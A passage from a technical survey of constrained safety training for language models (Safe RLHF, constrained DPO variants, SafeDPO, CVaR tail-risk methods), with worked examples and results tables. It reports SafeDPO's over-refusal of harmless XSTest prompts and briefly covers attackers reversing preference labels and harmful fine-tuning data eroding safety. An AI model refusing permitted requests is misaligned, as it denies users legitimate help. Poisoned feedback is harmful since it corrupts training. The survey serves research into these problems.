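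s(y₁) − s(y₂) = β·ln(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − β·ln(π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)).

Z cancels out of the difference, which under the Bradley–Terry assumption determines how often people prefer y₁. DPO therefore adjusts the network until its probabilities predict the recorded preferences. DPO needs a fixed set of response pairs and no reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues created suitable preferences by using the combined score to decide which response in each pair wins.

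Tests of the method used Alpaca-7B, one safety constraint and a public dataset of about 27,000 training pairs. For each of eight multipliers, the tests compared the predicted change in the average safety score with the change measured in a model trained with that multiplier.

| λ | Predicted change | Measured change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
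| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

In six of the eight cases, the prediction fell within the measured interval. In the other two, at 0.50 and 0.90, the model was slightly safer than predicted. The scores came from the same cost model used in training, so this tests the optimisation, not whether people would find the answers safer.

GPT-4 Turbo also compared the models' answers with Alpaca-7B's. At any given level of helpfulness, the new models were safer than the alternatives, which included the model from the first round of Safe RLHF. All the new models used a fixed weight, so fixing the weight probably didn't cause the poor results in the seven-weight experiment. But the training algorithms also differed, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

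A version for developers who have no reward or cost model trains one model on the helpfulness preferences and another on the safety preferences, then uses their probabilities as scores. This version did slightly worse, which Huang and colleagues attribute partly to those probabilities predicting people's preferences less reliably.

### How many samples the estimate needs

The exponential in Z is the weak point of the calculation. With β = 0.1, the value used in these experiments, one extra point of score multiplies a response's relative probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A few of the 128 sampled responses can therefore determine the estimate, and the sample will probably miss a very good response that the reference policy produces only once in 10,000 responses.

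Huang and colleagues found a related effect when they used fewer than about 100 responses per prompt. The estimated multiplier was then too high, especially for large safety margins. The number of prompts mattered less, and about 600 were enough for reasonably large margins. A multiplier that is too high makes the model safer than required, so this error is more likely to make the model less helpful than to make it miss the standard.

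### When the network falls short of the ideal policy

The formula for π_λ describes an ideal policy that can assign any probability to any response. A real network can only approximate this policy, and the best multiplier for the ideal policy may not be the best one for the network.

An obvious remedy is to train a model, measure its safety, adjust the multiplier and train again. Liu, Sun and Zheng did this in 2024 with a method called constrained DPO. Huang and colleagues object that it needs a new round of training for every multiplier and that its update doesn't clip the multiplier at zero.

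Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, avoid both problems. They start with the multiplier from the one-shot calculation, so the first guess is already close. After each pass through the training data, they sample 64 responses from the current model to each of 600 prompts, measure the average safety score and adjust the multiplier, clipping it at zero. They use as many passes as the one-shot method does, so the extra computation is mainly sampling and scoring.

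They again used Alpaca-7B to compare the two methods, this time for required safety improvements of 3 to 9 points. The repeated method came closer to the target throughout. The one-shot method tended to fall short of the smaller targets and overshoot the larger ones. The overshoot fits the finding that too few samples inflate the multiplier when the margin is large. The repeated method also produced more helpful models at the same level of safety.

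In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to be helpful while improving its harmlessness and humour scores by set amounts. Across 14 combinations of targets, the models generally met both constraints. When the targets were 0.2 each, helpfulness rose by 1.11. It rose by 0.78 with targets of 0.5 each, and fell by 0.02 with targets of 1.0 each. The gain in helpfulness therefore shrank faster as the targets rose.

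Zhang and colleagues also bound the error that comes from using a network. Let ν measure the largest gap between any ideal policy and the network closest to it. If training finds the best network for each multiplier, the error in meeting the constraints is at most proportional to the square root of ν. When all scores lie between −1 and 1, β is 0.1 and the multiplier is 1, the bound for the one-shot method is about 0.65 if ν is 0.01 and 0.065 if ν is 0.0001. The bound is therefore useful only if the network can match the ideal policy very closely.

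The repeated method has a looser bound than the one-shot method, although it did better in the experiments. The theory shows that both methods can come close to the constrained solution, but it doesn't explain why repeating helps.

### Removing unsafe responses altogether

All the methods so far limit an average. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead requires that no response be unsafe, the stricter requirement that Dai and colleagues began with and then relaxed. It gives unsafe responses a reward of minus infinity. The formula for π_λ then contains exp(−∞), which is zero, so the ideal policy never produces an unsafe response.

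No computer can train on an infinite penalty, but DPO only needs to know which response wins each comparison. A safe response must always beat an unsafe one, so the developer can impose the rule by editing the data:

| More helpful response | Less helpful response | Change to the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe or unsafe | None |
| Unsafe | Safe | Swap them, so that the safe response wins |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Remove the pair |

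The developer then runs ordinary DPO. The method uses only preference pairs and a safety label for each response, with no reward model, cost model or multiplier.

An optional margin Δ strengthens the push away from unsafe responses. In ordinary DPO, a pair loses influence as the network learns to favour the winner. Once the winner's score exceeds the loser's by 5, the pair has only 0.7% of its maximum influence on the next update, compared with 99.3% when Δ = 10. Kim and colleagues prove that the margin doesn't change the ideal policy. In their tests, safety was high for every Δ from 0 to 20, but a margin of 50 made the model less helpful.

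The experiments trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. A learned cost model rated between 95.5% and 97.9% of their responses as safe. Removing every preference pair with an unsafe winner, without swapping the winner and loser in any of them, worked much less well because the model needs to train on pairs in which the unsafe response loses.

Five human annotators then judged 200 responses from each of three models. They rated 94.3% of SafeDPO's responses safe, compared with 93.2% for Safe RLHF and 43% for the model before safety training. The two safety-trained models had nearly the same helpfulness scores, 0.499 and 0.497. Editing the dataset therefore worked as well as the much more complicated reinforcement learning, at least on these prompts.

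The untrained model scored 0.868 for helpfulness with the same annotators, although GPT-4 had rated SafeDPO the most helpful of all the models. Kim and colleagues suggest that safety influences GPT-4's helpfulness ratings. This matters for several of the other studies, which rely on GPT-4 to show that a model became safer without becoming less useful.

The drawback of the strict rule appeared on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones. Some of the harmless prompts sound dangerous, such as a question about killing someone in a video game.

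| Training method | Harmless prompts refused | Safe answers to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness only | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO without unsafe winners | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO on harmlessness only | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

SafeDPO refused 31 of the 250 harmless prompts, in full or in part, and Safe RLHF refused 8. SafeDPO has no thresholds, so a developer who also has a limit on refusals can't build it into the training and would have to check it separately afterwards.

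The guarantee of no unsafe responses holds only for the ideal policy. A network gives every response a nonzero probability, and the cost model classified 2% to 5% of the trained models' responses as unsafe. The proof also assumes the safety labels are correct, but a single wrong label trains the network to avoid a good answer, however helpful it is.

### Setting minimums on win rates

A developer who has only preference data can hold a model to minimum standards on several behaviours with *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (MOPO) (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026). Annotators compare responses on each behaviour separately. Training maximises how often the new model beats a comparison model on the primary behaviour, while requiring a minimum win rate on each of the others. For example, the new model's answers might have to be more harmless than the comparison model's at least 60%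 of the time.

The best policy has the same form as before, with win rates in place of reward scores. The algorithm gives each response in the dataset a weight based on that formula, and the network learns to imitate the responses in proportion to their weights.

A finite dataset gives only an estimate of each win rate, and optimisation tends to favour policies whose estimates are too high by chance. Agnihotri and colleagues therefore apply the minimum to a pessimistic estimate, which is the lowest win rate that reweighting the data can produce while the KL divergence from the original weighting stays below ε. If the measured win rate is 60% and ε is 0.02, the pessimistic estimate is about 50%, so a policy that seems to meet a 60% minimum would fail it. The developer sets ε, and a larger value gives more protection but leaves less room to improve the primary behaviour.

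Because developers often don't know what thresholds are achievable, the algorithm regularly resets each minimum to a fraction of the win rate that a recent version of the model reached. This undermines its use for minimum standards, because the minimums can fall as the model gets worse. If the fraction is 0.9 and the model always drops to its minimum, a win rate of 60% can fall to 54%, then 49%, then 44%. Resetting the minimums is a sensible way to explore trade-offs, but a developer with a real requirement should keep the threshold fixed.

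In one test, Agnihotri and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, to be helpful, harmless and humorous. The table gives average normalised scores from learned reward models. Rewards-in-Context is a competing method that includes the desired scores in the prompt.

| Method | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on helpfulness alone | 0.76 | −0.23 | −0.42 |
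| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| DPO on pairs where the behaviours agree | 0.12 | 0.05 | −0.01 |

MOPO gave the most balanced result, although Rewards-in-Context was slightly more harmless. In their conference slides, Agnihotri and colleagues also list four larger models, with up to 8 billion parameters, and report that MOPO consistently beat the alternatives. They judge success by the Pareto front, which shows whether a method finds good trade-offs. A developer with a fixed minimum would also need to know how often the trained model met it.

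### Certifying a minimum from a fixed dataset

A developer who knows how wrong the scores might be can turn a pessimistic estimate into a guarantee. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) derives such a guarantee for training on a fixed set of comparisons. Its main example maximises what one group of users wants while keeping a minimum level of welfare for another group. The same mathematics applies to making an assistant as safe as possible while keeping its helpfulness at or above a set minimum. This reverses the usual arrangement, and the minimum on helpfulness rules out an assistant that refuses everything.

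They estimate both sets of scores from the comparisons and find the multiplier by minimising the dual function, as in the one-shot method. They then subtract an error bound from the policy's estimated score. If the result is above the minimum, the policy meets the requirement with high probability. A more cautious version of the algorithm aims directly for a policy that passes this check.

The same idea shows whether any policy can meet the minimum. The developer considers a policy that always gives the response with the highest estimated helpfulness. If its estimated average is 0.80, the error bound is 0.15 and the minimum is 0.60, its true average is at least 0.65. This policy is therefore strictly feasible. It exceeds the minimum by at least 0.05, and this margin also limits how large the multiplier needs to be.

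The assumptions are demanding because the true scores must be a weighted sum of known features of the response, and the developer must be able to calculate averages over all prompts and responses exactly. Latham and Moharrami point out that exact calculation can be practical for a short list of candidate responses but is a substantial assumption for free text. The guarantee covers the average over a known set of prompts, so it doesn't protect any single user or apply when the prompts change.

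The error bound also grows quickly with the range of the scores. In its basic form, it depends on 1/(2 + e^(2B) + e^(−2B)), where B is the largest possible score. Raising B from 1 to 5 makes that number about 2,300 times smaller, so the developer would need roughly 5 million times as many comparisons to get the same bound. In the Safe RLHF experiments, the cost model's scores range from about −20 to 20. The paper that gives this bound also includes a tighter one, but this kind of guarantee is currently more useful for showing what a certificate would require than for certifying a chat assistant.

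### Choosing a method

| Method | Multiplier | Main cost | What the theory covers | Largest model tested | Most constraints tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Changes throughout training | PPO with separate reward and cost models | No guarantee for the trained network | 7 billion | 1 |
| One-shot | Fixed before training | Scoring 128,000 responses, then one DPO run | Average margin, up to network and score errors | 7 billion | 1 |
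| Repeated | Changes after each pass | Scoring 38,400 new responses per pass | Average margin, up to network error | 7 billion | 2 |
| SafeDPO | None | One DPO run | No unsafe responses from the ideal policy | 13 billion | 1 |
| MOPO | Changes throughout training | Training on weighted responses | Constrained solution for the ideal policy | 8 billion | 2 |

Safe RLHF requires the most computing resources because it uses the assistant, the reference policy, the reward model, the cost model and networks that estimate future scores during training. DPO avoids generating responses during training. Safe RLHF's multiplier can also oscillate, which can't happen in methods with a fixed multiplier.

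But as a model trains on a fixed dataset, it starts to write responses unlike any in the dataset, and nobody has scored those. Safe RLHF and the repeated method sample from the current model, so they can detect and correct a rise in unsafe answers, as long as the cost model classifies those answers as unsafe.

The repeated method is the best starting point for an engineer who has a working cost model and a threshold on an average. It starts from a calculated multiplier instead of a guess, then corrects it using the real network's behaviour. SafeDPO is a good choice when the only data are preference pairs with safety labels and some unnecessary refusals are acceptable. Because it takes a single ordinary DPO run, it is also a low-compute baseline that a more elaborate method should have to beat.

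The evidence for all these methods is narrow. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, no experiment had more than two constraints, and the tests used single exchanges instead of long conversations or tasks with tools. The studies of the one-shot method, the repeated method and SafeDPO are also not fully independent, because all three used preference data, a starting model and cost models from the team behind Safe RLHF. A flaw in that team's safety labels or cost models, such as a misplaced zero point, could affect the results of all three studies in the same way.

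## Guarding against rare but severe failures

Most of the methods described so far limit an average cost, which can be acceptable even when a few responses are terrible. Suppose a steady assistant gives 100 responses with a cost of 1 each, and an erratic assistant gives 98 responses with a cost of 0 and two with a cost of 50. Both average 1, so both meet or both fail any limit on the average, even though a cost of 1 might be a rude remark and a cost of 50 a working recipe for a poison. Averaging only the worst five responses gives 1 for the steady assistant and 20 for the erratic one.

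Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, prove that a limit on the average cost can still allow many responses with high costs. If costs can't be negative, a limit of 1 on the average allows almost 10% of responses to have a cost above 10. The share can be larger if very safe responses have negative costs, as in Safe RLHF.

### Measuring the tail

Each measure below summarises the two assistants' costs in a different way.

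| Measure | Steady assistant | Erratic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 1 |
| Value at risk, worst 5% | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR), worst 5% | 1 | 20 |
| Spectral risk, linear weights | 1 | 1.98 |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.1 | 1 | 13.7 |
| Share of responses with a cost above 10 | 0% | 2% |

Value at risk is the lowest cost that no more than 5% of responses exceed. It ranks the erratic assistant first, because only 2% of that assistant's responses have a cost above 0. The value at risk for two answers together can also exceed the sum of their separate values. If two independent answers each have a 4% chance of a cost of 50, the value at risk is 0 for each answer but 50 for the pair, because the chance that at least one goes wrong is 7.8%. CVaR, unlike value at risk, is coherent, which means it meets a set of conditions that rule out such results.

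CVaR is the average cost in the worst fraction α of cases:

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α)·∫₀^α VaR_u(C) du,

where VaR_u is the value at risk for the worst fraction u. Many papers use a shortcut, the average of all costs at or beyond the value at risk. As Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, point out, the shortcut is valid for continuous quantities. For the erratic assistant it would give 1 instead of 20, because every response costs at least 0.

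Spectral risk is a weighted average of the sorted costs, with weights that never fall as the costs rise:

∫₀¹ w(q)·Q(q) dq.

Here Q(q) is the cost at position q when costs are ranked from lowest (q = 0) to highest (q = 1), and the weights w(q) average 1. Linear weights, w(q) = 2q, barely distinguish the two assistants. Steeper weights, w(q) = 10q⁹, give the erratic one a weighted average cost of 9.1. CVaR is the special case in which the worst 5% of cases have a weight of 20 and the rest have a weight of 0.

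Entropic risk is (1/β)·ln E[e^(βC)]. For the erratic assistant, it is 1.3 when β is 0.01, which is close to the average cost, and 46 when β is 1, which is close to the worst cost.

A chance constraint limits how often the cost exceeds some level τ. With τ set to 10, the erratic assistant fails if at most 1% of responses may exceed it but passes if the limit is 2%, and it would still pass if its two bad responses cost 5,000 each. A CVaR limit is stricter because it also takes into account how large the costs are. If the worst 5% of responses must average at most 10, no more than 5% can cost more than 10, and the further those responses exceed 10, the more they raise the average.

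These measures are useful only when costs differ in severity. If the cost is 1 when harm occurs and 0 otherwise, CVaR equals the harm rate divided by the tail fraction α, as long as the rate is below α. With a 5% tail, limiting CVaR to 0.1 is the same as limiting the harm rate to 0.5%. A developer with a yes-or-no cost can therefore get the same protection by lowering the ordinary threshold on average cost.

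### One prompt or all prompts together

A language model's costs vary because some prompts are riskier than others and because the same prompt can produce different responses. A developer can calculate CVaR for each prompt and average the results, or pool the responses to all prompts and calculate it once.

Suppose 2% of prompts always get a response with a cost of 50, and the rest always get one with a cost of 0. The pooled CVaR for the worst 5% of responses is 20. Computed separately for each prompt, CVaR is 50 for the risky prompts and 0 for the others, which averages to 1, the same as the ordinary average cost. If every prompt instead has a 2% chance of a response with a cost of 50, both methods give 20. The per-prompt method therefore gives extra weight to occasional bad responses to a prompt, but not to the few prompts that always go wrong.

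Pooling is the better default for a minimum standard, because a user who sends one of the risky prompts in the first case gets a harmful answer every time. Its drawback in training is that the worst responses in a pool come mostly from the hardest prompts, where even the best possible answer may score badly.

### Training on the tail

CVaR is awkward to optimise directly because the set of worst cases changes whenever the policy changes. An equivalent formula, which mathematicians call the variational form, avoids this:

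CVaR_α(C) = the minimum over η of η + E[max(0, C − η)]/α.

For the erratic assistant and a 5% tail, the expression is 39 at η = −1, 20 at η = 0 and 26 at η = 10. Its minimum over η is the CVaR, which occurs when η equals the value at risk. During training, the program raises η when more than 5% of costs exceed it and lowers it when fewer do. For a fixed η, the expression is an ordinary average, so the multiplier methods can use η + max(0, C − η)/α in place of the cost C.

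The formula also shows that a pooled limit is always at least as strict as a per-prompt one, because pooling uses a single η for all prompts instead of the best η for each.

A more direct method generates a batch, keeps the worst fraction α and trains only on that. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard update, written for returns, where low values are bad:

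(1/(αN))·Σ (R_i − q)·∇ log π(i), summed over the cases with R_i ≤ q.

N is the batch size, R_i is the return of case i, π(i) is the probability of the actions taken in it, and q is the estimated return at the edge of the tail. Since R_i is below q for the worst cases, the update makes them less likely.

Training on the tail takes a lot of data. With a 1% tail, a batch of 64 responses contains 0.64 useful ones on average. If the program keeps the single worst response, that response also sets q, so R_i − q is zero and the policy doesn't change. To get 64 useful responses on average, the developer would have to generate 6,400.

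Throwing away the best cases also causes what Greenberg and colleagues call blindness to success. In their maze, the agent gains 16 points for reaching the goal and loses a point for each step. The short route passes a post where a guard is present in 20% of episodes, and an agent that meets the guard loses 32 points on average. The short route has the better average return, but the long route is better in the worst 5% of episodes. An agent given standard CVaR training never learns the long route, because it trains only on the worst 5% of each batch, and in all of those episodes it met a guard or failed to reach the goal.

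Early in training, about 90% of episodes reached neither the goal nor the guard and had the same low return. When every episode in the tail has the same return, the update is zero. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) describes a maze where returns in the tail are also identical, and *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) still treats slow learning from the worst cases as a problem.

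Greenberg and colleagues make two changes. They first train on the whole batch, then gradually shrink it to the worst 5%, so that early updates include successful episodes. They also generate more episodes with difficult conditions, such as a guard who is usually present, and correct for this oversampling in the update. If they could sample only from the tail, the variance of the update would fall by at least a factor of 1/α, which would cancel the loss of data. But oversampling requires control over the conditions. A developer has that control over a simulated guard, but can't make a language model's unlucky responses more frequent in the same way.

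Mead and colleagues keep every case but replace any return above a cap with the cap. This is the variational form with η held fixed, since min(R, η) = η − max(0, η − R). Successful cases still contribute because they score higher than failures, although a good success scores the same as an adequate one. The correct cap is the value at risk of the best policy, which is unknown in advance, so the program estimates it from recent batches.

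One of their tests is a game in which the agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. Betting everything each time gives the highest average, but it leaves the agent with nothing unless it wins all six bets, which happens 26% of the time. Capped training did better than the standard CVaR methods when trained on the same amount of experience. An agent that makes several decisions also needs its running total as an input, because the right bet depends on how much it has already won or lost.

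### Finding failures that almost never occur

Ordinary reinforcement learning lowers the probability of a bad response directly only when the model produces that response during training. As the model improves, this happens less and less often. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a second model to find the bad responses. Each round has four steps:

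1. The main model generates responses, and ordinary reinforcement learning updates it.
2. The second model generates responses that are likely to score badly.
3. The program weights these so that they represent a target distribution, proportional to p(y)·e^(−βr(y)), where p(y) is the main model's probability of response y and r(y) is its reward.
4. An extra update lowers the main model's probability of the weighted responses, while the second model trains to match the target more closely.

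Suppose the main model gives a bad response with a reward of −5 once in a thousand responses, and all its other responses have a reward of 5. With β = 1, the bad response makes up 96% of the target distribution. The factor p(y) keeps the search on failures that the main model might produce.

In a small test with two-word completions, the researchers could calculate the total probability of offensive output exactly. Ordinary training reduced it quickly at first, then barely at all. The new method kept reducing it, with almost the same average reward. The researchers then trained models with 135 million and about 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, giving every method the same number of generated responses. The new method used half of its responses for the second model, so the main model had half as many updates. The method still gave a better trade-off between average reward and bad responses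 when bad responses were rare.

That result depends on training the main model almost to its limit. When Zhao and colleagues weakened the KL penalty, so that more training still helped a lot, ordinary methods with twice as many updates did far better. The second model is also a hazard because it is meant to write harmful text. At the scale of these experiments it could do little damage, but a developer using a capable model would have to guard it carefully.

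A deliberately unsafe model can also help estimate how often rare failures happen. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers a model's internal activity to make harmful responses more common, then corrects for the change. Suppose the normal model gives a harmful response to some prompt once in 10,000 times and the steered one does so 20% of the time. In 500 samples, the normal model would probably give no harmful responses, while the steered one would give about 100. If steering made each of those 2,000 times as likely, each counts as 1/2,000 of a response, and the estimate is 100/(2,000 × 500), or one in 10,000. The paper reports estimating probabilities of this size with 500 samples. The method can still miss harms that steering doesn't make more likely.

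### Language models trained on their worst responses

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) adapts the gradual schedule of Greenberg and colleagues to training from human feedback. Training starts with every response in a batch, then drops more and more of the best ones. The models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, are old and small by current standards. They were trained to continue film reviews positively and online comments without toxicity.

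On the most negative film reviews, GPT-2's average sentiment score was −2.61 before training, −1.16 after ordinary training and −0.44 after risk-averse training. Toxicity also fell. Perplexity, which is higher for less natural text, rose slightly from 44.3 to 47.4. In further runs, narrowing the tail from the worst 40% to the worst 20% raised the average reward from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

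These scores cover the hardest prompts, so they don't show how often the model fails badly on an ordinary one. Some of the improvement also came from continuations that make less sense. For example, one prompt calls a film awful and its plot stupid, and the risk-averse model adds that the acting "was fantastic".

A developer who trains for one tail size has to retrain to change it. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, give the model α as an extra input, so the developer can choose the tail size after training. A small network turns α into a mixture of five sets of extra parameters, which add about 1% to the size of the model. Training uses the variational form, and another network predicts η for each prompt and α.

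The main experiments used a model with 70 million parameters, trained on tails of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% and tested on tail sizes in between. The table gives average scores for the worst 20% and worst 80% of responses, where higher is better.

| Model | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Film reviews, worst 20% | Film reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
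| Trained for the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Trained for exactly the tested tail | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| One adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The adjustable model performed nearly as well as models trained for each tail size. Stating the desired risk level in an untrained model's prompt worked badly, with a harmlessness score of 0.98 in the worst 20%.

The table also gives reason to doubt that developers need the adjustment for harmlessness. The model trained for the worst 10% scored 9.14 in the worst 80%, almost as high as the specialised model, so a developer could use the cautious model everywhere. On film reviews, however, the same caution lowered the score from 0.91 to 0.79. A cautious assistant might also be less helpful, but the harmlessness test didn't measure that.

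Liu and colleagues offer no rule for choosing α, and they warn that a user could select a large value to make the model less careful. They recommend restricting α to a tested range in high-stakes uses. The narrowest tail in their training is the worst 10%, but when millions of people use an assistant, failures as rare as one in 10,000 matter.

### Comparing whole distributions

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the new model's whole distribution of costs with the reference model's. Under first-order stochastic dominance, the new model is safer if, when both sets of costs are sorted from lowest to highest, its cost is no higher than the reference model's at any position. Neither the steady nor the erratic assistant is safer by this test, because the erratic one has lower costs at 98% of positions and a much higher cost at the other 2%.

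Full dominance is hard to train for, so Chittepu and colleagues add up the improvements over the reference model and require the total to reach a minimum κ:

∫₀¹ w(q)·max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q)) dq ≥ κ.

The weights w(q) can emphasise the tail in the same way as in spectral risk. With CVaR weights, only the highest costs count.

The formula adds up improvements without subtracting deterioration. If the steady assistant is the reference and the erratic one is the new model, the improvement with equal weights is 0.98 × 1 = 0.98. The new model would pass a requirement of 0.9 although its worst responses have 50 times the cost. CVaR weights for the worst 5% don't fix this. The improvement is then 20 × 0.03 × 1 = 0.6 and the deterioration is 20 × 0.02 × 49 = 19.6, but the formula still counts only the improvement. Unlike a direct limit on CVaR, Chittepu and colleagues' guarantee of lower spectral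 risk therefore needs the deterioration to be small, which they say typically happens by the end of training.

They trained a model with 3 billion parameters under seven weightings, three times each, and compared the results with Safe RLHF. They used the cost model from training to classify responses as safe or unsafe, and GPT-4o-mini to compare answers to HarmBench, a separate set of harmful prompts. The table shows six of the seven weightings.

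| Method | Rated safe by the cost model | Less harmful than Safe RLHF on HarmBench | More harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| Equal weights | 92% | 38% | 40% |
| Value at risk | 88% | 40% | 32% |
| CVaR | 97% | 29% | 25% |
| Linear | 94% | 34% | 29% |
| Power | 96% | 30% | 21% |
| Exponential | 96% | 28% | 20% |

Equal weights did no better than Safe RLHF, so the gain to 97% probably comes from emphasising the tail rather than from comparing distributions as such. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but lower costs in the tail, which is the intended trade-off. The CVaR, value-at-risk and linear versions received lower helpfulness scores from the reward model, while the power and exponential versions were about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

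The difference was smaller under the independent judge. The CVaR version led on HarmBench by 29% to 25%, which is within the variation between training runs, and only the power and exponential versions had a clear lead. Value at risk produced the lowest share of safe responses according to the training cost model but did reasonably well on HarmBench, which is a reason not to rely on the cost model alone. For a developer who wants a safer tail without losing helpfulness, the moderately steep weightings look like a better choice than CVaR.

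### Limiting how many examples get worse

Further training can undo a model's earlier safety training, especially if the new data contain harmful examples. Entesari and Fazlyab use a chance constraint to prevent this. Their method is supervised, so the model imitates recorded answers instead of learning from a reward. They keep 5,000 examples of safe answers and measure how far each answer's log-probability has fallen since the further training began. The constraint allows at most 5% of the examples to fall by more than 0.1, which is roughly a 10% fall in the answer's probability.

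A count of violations doesn't change smoothly, so it has no useful gradient. Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a ramp that is never smaller than the count, and define

g = average of max(0, 1 + β(Δ_i − τ)) − α.

If g is at most 0, the chance constraint holds. In the experiments τ was 0.1, β was 10 and α was 0.05, so the ramp simplifies to 10·max(0, Δ_i), and the average of max(0, Δ_i) must be at most 0.005. Improvements on some examples can't offset losses on others, but one answer that loses 2 counts the same as twenty that lose 0.1 each. The tested method is therefore closer to the rectified training of Peng and colleagues than to a pure limit on how often failures occur.

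Each update changes the ordinary training step as little as possible. Let u be the gradient of the training loss, v the gradient of g, and d the direction of the update. Ordinary training uses d = −u. The new method looks for

the d closest to −u, subject to v·d ≤ −κg,

where κ sets how quickly the model must return to the limit. If −u already meets the condition, nothing changes. Otherwise the closest direction lies exactly on the boundary and differs from −u only along v, so d = −u − λv. Substituting this into v·d = −κg gives

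λ = (κg − u·v)/‖v‖².

Suppose −u = (3, 1) and v = (0, 1), so the ordinary step would increase g. At the limit, where g = 0, the method is the same as Tercan and Prabhu's projection, and the step becomes (3, 0). If the model is over the limit, with g = 0.02 and κ = 50, λ is 2 and the step is (3, −1), which reduces g. If it is below the limit, with g = −0.02, the method allows the ordinary step. The number λ acts like a Lagrange multiplier that the program recalculates at every step. In the experiments, κ was 1 divided by the learning rate, so each step is sized to remove the whole excess.

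To test the method, Entesari and Fazlyab trained three models on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful. The table shows the results when the other half were school maths problems. The first number in each cell is the share of 700 harmful prompts that got a harmful answer, and the second is maths accuracy.

| Model | Before this training | Ordinary training | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
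| Qwen 3.5, 4 billion parameters | 35.0%, 17.0% | 63.7%, 63.3% | 36.0%, 26.7% |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion parameters | 54.6%, 25.0% | 68.1%, 30.0% | 54.8%, 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 78.6%, 17.5% | 89.4%, 35.5% | 79.4%, 26.8% |

The constraint kept the harm rate almost unchanged, but the smallest model lost most of its gain in maths. It lost little or no accuracy on two easier classification tasks. When the harmful share of the data for one of those tasks rose from 5% to 50%, the harm rate rose from 31.1% to 34.0% with the constraint and from 42.5% to 54.6% without it.

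The constraint preserves a model's starting level of safety, even if that level is poor. Before the team's own safety training, the two larger models gave harmful answers to 43.4% and 55.3% of the prompts. The training raised those rates, and the constraint then preserved the higher ones. It also didn't fully protect the tail, as the 9-billion-parameter model's harm score at the 90th percentile rose from 0.78 to between 0.82 and 0.86 on the three tasks.

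Each constrained step takes about twice as long, and noise in small batches can break the guarantee. The constraint also covers recorded answers to a fixed set of prompts, so it can miss harmful responses the model now writes. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest applying it to the model's own responses in future work.

### Errors in the feedback count for more

CVaR also equals the highest average cost that can be produced by reweighting the cases, if no case may count more than 1/α times its usual weight. With a 1% tail, one wrongly scored response can therefore count 100 times as much as in an ordinary average, so mistakes in the feedback matter more in the tail.

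Suppose one response in 1,000 is severely harmful, and the cost model assigns a very high cost to all of these but also to 1% of harmless responses. About 1.1% of responses then have a very high cost, and 91% of those are harmless. Training on this tail would mostly teach the model to avoid harmless responses, including refusals like the one that the older Safe RLHF cost model scored as unsafe.

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study deliberate errors, in which an attacker reverses some of the annotators' choices. Apart from factors that don't depend on α, their bound on the total loss over K rounds with F reversed choices is

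√(K/α) + F/α.

The first term comes from ordinary sampling error and the second from the attack. Narrowing the tail from all cases to the worst 5% multiplies the first by about 4.5 and the second by 20.

Their remedy gives less weight to comparisons where the reward model is still very uncertain, because a reversed choice does the most damage there. The program sets each weight before it sees the annotator's choice, so the attacker can't exploit the weighting. In a small simulated problem with 6,000 rounds, 20 reversed choices and a 20% tail, the total loss was 2,603 to 2,700, depending on the type of attack. A version that planned for the same number of reversals but weighted all comparisons equally lost 5,367 to 5,505.

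A third method, which assumed that nobody had tampered with the feedback, sometimes lost less than either of the two cautious methods, but its error estimates became invalid as the number of reversed choices grew. The theory also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which isn't true of a language model's reward.

A developer can catch many of these errors by having people check the responses with the highest costs before training on them. The 1% tail of 10,000 responses is only 100 responses. If most of those are harmless, the developer should fix the cost model before narrowing the tail, because a narrower tail would only give the model's mistakes more weight.

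## Enforcing limits on every update or every action

A limit on an average, or on the average of the worst cases, still permits some failures. The developer of a robot that works near people may want no violations at all, but keeping the same training method and setting the threshold to zero works badly.

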